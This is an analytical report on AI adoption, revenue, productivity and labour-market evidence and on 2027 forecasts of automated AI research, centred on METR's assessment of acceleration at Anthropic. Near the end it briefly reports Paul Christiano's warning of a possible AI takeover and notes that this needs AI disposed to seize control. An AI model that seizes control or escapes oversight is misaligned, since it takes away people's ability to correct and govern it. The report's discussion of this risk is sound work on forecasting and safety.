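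Early on such a curve, few people use the technology, but use is growing fast. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that 8 percent of American employees used AI at work every day in 2025, up from 4 percent a year earlier. A sceptic could cite the 92 percent who did not use it daily, and an enthusiast could cite the doubling. By August 2026 the share had doubled again, to 16 percent. A forecast needs both the level and the growth rate, because the level alone does not show that use is growing, and a doubling could be a rise from one worker in a million to two.

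### Working time and revenue against forecasts

LEAP's organisers asked experts to forecast the percentage of US working hours in which people use generative AI, which is a better measure of intensity. The median forecasts were 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030, as quoted on the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The share was 5.7 percent by the end of 2025, according to Todd.

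The experts expected adoption to grow faster than it did, but from a starting point that was too low. The survey gave them a figure of 2 percent for late 2024, taken from an early version of a research paper. The paper's revised range was 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1 percent. The experts had therefore predicted a doubling in about a year, while the best estimates show an increase of about 40 percent. If that pace continued, the share would reach 8 percent around the end of 2026 and 11 percent a year later, so the forecast for 2027 now looks low. But the range for 2024 is so wide that the true growth rate could be quite different. The prediction market gave a 52 percent chance that the 2027 figure would be below 10 percent, while Todd's forecast was 12 percent.

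Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have improved. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, described by TechInformed, compared firms' answers to the Census survey's question about the next six months with what they later reported. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

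Revenue forecasts have tended to be too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd it had already reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, the measure that depends most directly on customers, but overestimated progress on most others. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026 looked clearly wrong in March, but was nearly right by July if OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are combined. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

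Revenue grew much faster than the number of users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so the total more than tripled in seven months. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent. Some of the new revenue came from consumers and other countries, but existing business customers must also have been spending far more each, probably because of programming agents, which use a lot of computing power. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Someone who correctly forecast the number of companies using AI could therefore still have been badly wrong about revenue.

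### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025 newspapers reported that, according to MIT, 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and read public accounts of more than 300 AI projects.

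The 95 percent comes from a funnel, which shows how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of product:

| Stage | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Only 20 percent of the organisations had run a pilot of a task-specific tool, and 5 percent had implemented one successfully, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The headline failure rate also includes the 80 percent that never ran one. With general chatbots, four out of five organisations that ran a pilot implemented the product.

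Challapally and colleagues invited the misreading by writing in their summary that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". That doesn't follow from their table, in which 40 percent have successfully implemented chatbots. They counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so companies that hadn't measured the effect counted the same as companies that had measured it and found none. They describe their figures as directionally accurate, since the figures come from interviews and not from company accounts. They recommend agents that remember and learn as the remedy, and Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents.

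McKinsey's larger survey, though also based on self-reports, helps to explain the low number. In 2026, 37 percent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of profit to it and called the effect significant, so about 95 percent of organisations do fall short of a standard that high. There is good evidence that most companies had not yet made much money from AI, but nobody has shown that 95 percent of pilots fail.

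### Gartner's prediction about AI agents

In June 2025 Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle, predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. Agentic projects use AI that plans and carries out several steps on its own. In its press release, Gartner cited a poll of 3,412 people who attended one of its webinars, 19 percent of whom said their organisations had invested significantly in agents. The poll did not cover cancellations, so the 40 percent figure is the analysts' judgment.

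Nobody will be able to check the prediction, even though it has a number and a date. Gartner didn't specify whether it meant projects that existed in June 2025 or all projects started by 2027, and no public register lists either. A company can also rename a project, merge it with another or stop using it without announcing it. Gartner complained that many vendors were relabelling ordinary chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors sold real ones. The cancellation rate could depend heavily on whether the relabelled products count.

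Even if Gartner's prediction about cancelled projects comes true, it will be weak evidence against agents. Companies often cancel experimental software projects, and a firm that cancels four of ten and keeps the best six has used agents successfully. Gartner also made a bold forecast in favour of agents in the same press release, though few people repeat it. It predicted that agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. So far, use at large companies is growing. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue that were expanding agents beyond pilots rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

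### Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs on productivity

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast about 9 percent over the same decade. Both started with the share of work that AI could take over or speed up.

| Step | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs |
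|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | About 20% of tasks | 25% of tasks |
| Part of this that pays within ten years | 23% | No separate reduction |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 25% |
| Saving on each affected task | 27% of labour cost, or 14.4% of total cost | Counts reassigned workers and new tasks as well |
| Total gain in ten years | 0.66% | 9% |

Acemoglu's final step is a multiplication:

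productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

With Goldman Sachs's 25 percent of tasks, the same formula gives 3.6 percent, so the share of tasks explains more of the disagreement than anything else. The rest of Goldman Sachs's 9 percent comes mainly from assuming that people whose work AI takes over will produce something else, and that AI will create new kinds of work. The two totals also measure slightly different things. Acemoglu's is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, while Goldman Sachs's is output per hour of work, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

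The weakest number in Acemoglu's calculation is the 23 percent. It comes from a study of when it would be profitable for a company to build a computer vision system, for example to inspect the ingredients in a bakery. Such a system needs its own data and engineers, whereas an office can try a language model that somebody else has trained for almost nothing, so the share of profitable tasks should be much higher for language models. Acemoglu, however, argued that even 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the experiments behind his 27 percent saving covered easy tasks with clear measures of success, such as customer service replies. Allowing for harder tasks reduced his estimate to 0.53 percent.

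By the end of 2025, people were using AI in 5.7 percent of working hours, more than the 4.6 percent of tasks that Daron Acemoglu expected it to affect within a decade. Putting 5.7 percent into his formula gives a productivity gain of 0.82 percent. This doesn't refute his forecast, because an hour with some help from a chatbot isn't the same as a task on which AI cuts labor costs by 27 percent. But his estimate now depends on the savings being small.

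Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, or a little under half a percent a year. This falls between the forecasts of Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu, which work out at nearly 0.9 percent and less than 0.07 percent a year, respectively. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

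### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of better models from the development of useful products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They think better models can appear every few months, but that diffusion is limited by how fast human institutions change and usually takes decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, so they do not expect its effects to be small.

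Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons for the slow pace of AI adoption. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have to test a system in real conditions because laboratory results can mislead. For example, a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis relied partly on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, which made it look better at prediction than it was. Firms also gain little until they reorganise around a technology, as factories did with electric motors. Early adoption figures also exaggerate how much people use AI. Around 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the data available to Narayanan and Kapoor implied that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They therefore doubted that it was spreading faster than the personal computer had, since buying a computer required a much larger commitment than trying a free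 website.

One counterargument is that people are using AI more intensively. The share of working hours spent using AI has since risen above their range, daily use among American workers has quadrupled in a little over two years, and revenue has more than tripled in seven months. Existing users also get a new model as soon as the company makes it available.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project raised a different objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that AI needs to spread to only one industry, AI research, to change the pace of everything else. An AI company can use a new model to work on its own code the day the model finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which strongly supports this part of their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that other organisations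 would still have to test and adopt the inventions that faster research produced.

Workers' accounts mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at American organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. These organisations resemble factories that installed electric motors without changing their layout. The survey cannot show how long the reorganisation will take, and four years is too short to test a theory about change over decades. But the evidence from 2026 counts against the more specific claim that intensive use was spreading slowly.

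### Output and jobs so far

AI's clearest effect on economic output comes from spending on building it. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. He thought AI was responsible for roughly half of GDP growth, because without it, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have encouraged other investment. This spending raises GDP whether or not the data centres make anyone more productive. Investors began to doubt that they would when AI shares fell in autumn 2026.

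Evidence that using AI raises output is more limited. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that labour productivity in Europe between 2021 and 2025 was higher where more firms had adopted AI, especially for image recognition and process automation. The method accounts for permanent differences, such as Denmark always being more productive than Bulgaria, but it can't rule out that businesses that were already improving had more money to spend on AI.

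Most firms report no effect on the number of people they employ. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the answers:

| Survey | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

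National figures are consistent with this. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million total layoffs and dismissals a month. The count is only a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it.

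Companies can cut entry-level hiring without laying anyone off, and studies disagree about how AI has affected young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November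 2026).

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A 19 percent gap between exposed and other jobs for young people could mean that exposed jobs fell by 19 percent while others stayed level, or that exposed jobs fell by 9 percent while others grew by 12 percent. ChatGPT also appeared just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, both of which would have hurt programmers even without AI. The Canadian result suggests that the whole decline should not be attributed to AI, but a general slump does not easily explain the American and French results, since exposed occupations did worse than others. AI has most likely reduced openings for beginners in some occupations, though nobody has measured well by how much.

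At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with up to a year's experience fell from 15 percent in 2023 to about 7 percent by late 2025. The median LEAP expert expected the share to stay close to 7 percent until 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Managers have so far predicted more job losses than they later reported. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, about half that share reported a reduction, but 39 percent expected one over the next year. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

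## November and December 2026: What forecasts say about 2027

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for automated AI research much earlier, mostly because of one report. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. The latest large survey of AGI dates predates that report, and its respondents still put AGI decades away.

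### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

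The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
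| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining almost two years' worth of progress in one year. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic's models accelerated less than the figure suggests, because earlier scores that are too low make the later rise look steeper.

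Unreleased models also affect the result. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and otherwise an unchanged rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

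METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said this information could help other developers move faster. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague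 without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's judgment is more credible because it was willing to criticise Anthropic. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

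Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

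### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

On the same day, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that used METR's estimate. They first worked out how much of the acceleration came from AI, and used 1.7 as the speedup from AI alone. A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast.

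Their own model had not predicted a speedup this large by November. The chance was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of those they published in August. The speedup put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The new forecast is mainly about when a company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Now every member of the team thinks it will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

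They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much extra uplift each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
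| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs. The third gives July if AI was barely automating research a year ago, and December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, so their dates could be too late. But the reported uplift may be exaggerated, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

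The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many histories under different assumptions. The team kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and these reach the milestone very soon. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because histories that match both figures have slower growth than most of those that match November alone.

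The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's assessment, the reported uplift and the automation figures all describe Anthropic, so an error about the company could affect most of the rows. The filtered runs are also a small and unusual minority of the model's histories. The team looked for reasons its model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

How far one surprising report should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster believed before. Suppose METR's method would find a speedup of 1.7 or more 80 percent of the time if it was real, and 10 percent of the time if it was not. Someone who had thought such a speedup 4 percent likely should raise that to:

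(0.04 × 0.8)/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Someone who started at 30 percent should end at 77 percent. The accuracy figures are invented, but the example shows why a forecaster who trusted the August model should have remained quite doubtful. There were also reasons to start higher. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

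### Why dates for AGI are decades apart

The other current forecasts cover a very wide range:

| Forecaster | Event | Made | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | AGI | April to May 2026 | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | AGI | April to May 2026 | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | AGI | By December 2025 | 50% by 2030 | None stated |
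| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | November 2026 | By 2030 | None stated |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |

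The combined Metaculus and Manifold figure comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It is a year old, so it predates 2026's results in mathematics and METR's work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) gives his own view and Patel's in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at "not so far under" even odds, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

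Much of the difference between the forecasts of 2027 and 2050 comes from their definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one field, while LEAP's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale within a price limit and be recognized as AGI by a panel vote. A company could automate its research in secret years before a panel of outsiders voted that AGI had arrived.

Definitions explain much less of the difference between LEAP's forecast and the last row of the table. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet LEAP's standard of ability, so only LEAP's conditions on price, availability and the vote would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039. Someone who held both views would give about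 a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and much less before 2028. The AI Futures Project gives 35 to 65 percent.

LEAP's survey closed on May 11, six months before METR's assessment, and forecasts can change substantially in less time than that. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from the end of 2028 into 2027 in less than three months. LEAP's panelists had also raised their expectations of AI before the report. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact on society, superforecasters' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.5 to 7.9 in nine months, and experts' rose from 7.9 to 8.1. But even if the panel's AGI dates moved two or three years earlier, they would still be in the 2040s.

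LEAP's medians assume that AGI comes this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. Without that assumption, by the calculation above, AGI would reach even odds in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and this condition could matter more for 2027. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 60 percent chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall probability is 45 percent.

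The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI automates its own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that automated research could be near but doubts that expertise in everything else will follow quickly. Progress in other fields may depend on data that a company has to collect from the outside world. In the AI Futures Model, however, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an all-round expert is another stage of AI research, which AI that is good at research completes quickly. METR measured only the automation of AI research, so its results don't resolve this disagreement.

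Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also distinguishes reaching full automation from accelerating afterwards. He moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving itself faster until it reaches superintelligence. Such an explosion requires that better AI supplies more research labour, that this labour increases total research even if computing power stays fixed, and that the extra research produces enough further improvement. Davidson became much more confident that AI will supply the labour, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still prevent it from increasing total research. He says the evidence "could still go either way".

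Paul Christiano, who in 2022 gave AI only an 8 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, is now among the most alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In a podcast with Patel, he described a possible takeover within six to 12 months, Mowshowitz reports. The two statements are compatible because he described the earlier takeover only as a possibility. Neither statement predicts when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2027 and still think a takeover unlikely, because a takeover requires AI that is both able and disposed to seize control.

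### From benchmark gains to automated research

The case for 2027 depends on inferring from rising benchmark scores that researchers are working faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster they would have to be. She is now at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software, and AI research assistants directly speed up only the software. Suppose each normally provides half of all progress. To double the total while training compute grows as before, software must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays on its old trend, then:

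labour uplift = (software speedup)²

A twofold to threefold software speedup therefore requires a fourfold to ninefold uplift. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because faster researchers use up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

That is far above the factor of 2 to 2.5 in most estimates from earlier in 2026. The main evidence for it is a series of informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported their speedup with emoji reactions. By October they reported a factor of 12. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a more formal staff survey was nearly useless for judging risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

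Tadepalli thinks an uplift of this size is implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts the company would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 percent of its staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

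His comparison leaves out the gains AI had already brought by late 2025. GPT-5.2 was already useful when it appeared then, so the answers cover only the improvement since. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's staff thought AI made them 20 to 40 percent faster. Multiplying the upper figure by 1.3 gives a total uplift of about 1.8, still far below ten. Either researchers at Anthropic get much more from AI than those at OpenAI, or AI labour explains less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

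Computing power for experiments is the most likely alternative cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli estimates that if the compute used for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 divided by 1.24) to explain. He expects that Anthropic did give its researchers more chips, because a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. AI would still be an indirect cause of that growth in compute, but the supply of chips would limit how long the growth could continue.

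Evidence from other companies is mixed. Epoch AI's public index of the best released models has risen steadily since September 2024, without clearly accelerating. Google's recent models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tadepalli sees this as evidence against the idea that a lead in automated research decides which company is ahead, since Google's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. But public models lag behind the ones companies use internally, and Anthropic may have reached this stage first.

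The capability index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on a growing number of them. Even if models improve twice as fast on such tasks, they may not improve twice as fast at deciding what to study. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but had become harder to measure.

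### Research judgment

Sherburn (2026) tested AI's research judgment directly in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research. The AI model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or after 120 hours in total. Models are scored on efficiency, and one that reaches an expert's result with half as much experimental computing has a multiplier of two.

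Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 AI models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, entirely above the experts' level. Its cost per run was about one-thirtieth of the experts' average. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

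This is the best direct evidence that AI's research judgment is improving quickly, but the final scores of leading models on the same tests have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both results can be right because extra computing often raises scores only slightly. Suppose an expert needs twice as much computing to raise a score from 60 to 63. A model that reaches 63 with the expert's original amount has a multiplier of two, although its score is only three points higher. If returns diminish further at higher scores, steady score gains can produce an accelerating multiplier.

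TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test choosing one, which is a large part of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly consistent, and had AI models judge them. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was a little over a third of the way from chance to the human level.

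The two tests cover different subjects and models, so they can't show the exact limits of AI's judgment. Together they suggest that in autumn 2026 AI was better at planning experiments on a given problem than at choosing which problem was worth working on. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need both skills.

### What could slow progress in 2027

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of specific bottlenecks. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's article, names two general limits. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. More efficient methods could ease both limits, so Forethought expects them to slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

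Electricity limits how many chips companies can run. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, a rise of about 16 percent a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says growth is limited by slow grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory). In Texas and Northern Virginia, planned projects would need far more power than the grid can now supply. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so computing power can grow much faster than electricity use, but some sites planned for 2027 will open late or not at all.

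Chip sales have not yet fallen. On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). But the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, the day METR published its assessment (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

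A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to raise money for new data centres but has less effect on those already under construction, so the largest effect on computing power would probably come after 2027. AI companies could also pay for more of their chips without investors' help if their revenue kept growing at its recent pace. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

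The effect of slower growth in computing power depends on how much progress now comes from software. If training compute normally provides half of all progress, as assumed earlier, a speedup of 1.7 means software is improving 2.4 times as fast as before. Halving the growth of training compute would then reduce overall progress from 1.7 to 1.45 times the old rate. The slowdown would be larger if chips for experiments also ran short.

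Governments or companies could also slow progress deliberately. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Founders and chief scientists from several leading companies have since asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The measures already scheduled are much weaker, because they are voluntary and don't limit how capable a model may be. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

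### Forecasts to check in 2027

Forecasts of 2027 benchmark results and repeated surveys will be easier to score than forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The test for a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on which team a company would prefer, and a company could reach that point without dismissing anyone or announcing it. Todd extended the same automation figures that the AI Futures Project used and concluded that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, which only evidence from inside the company could confirm.

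| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| "Powerful AI" exists | Anthropic, March 2025 | Early 2027 | Redwood Research's test: false if by the start of July AI clearly cannot do AI research without humans, most remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs |
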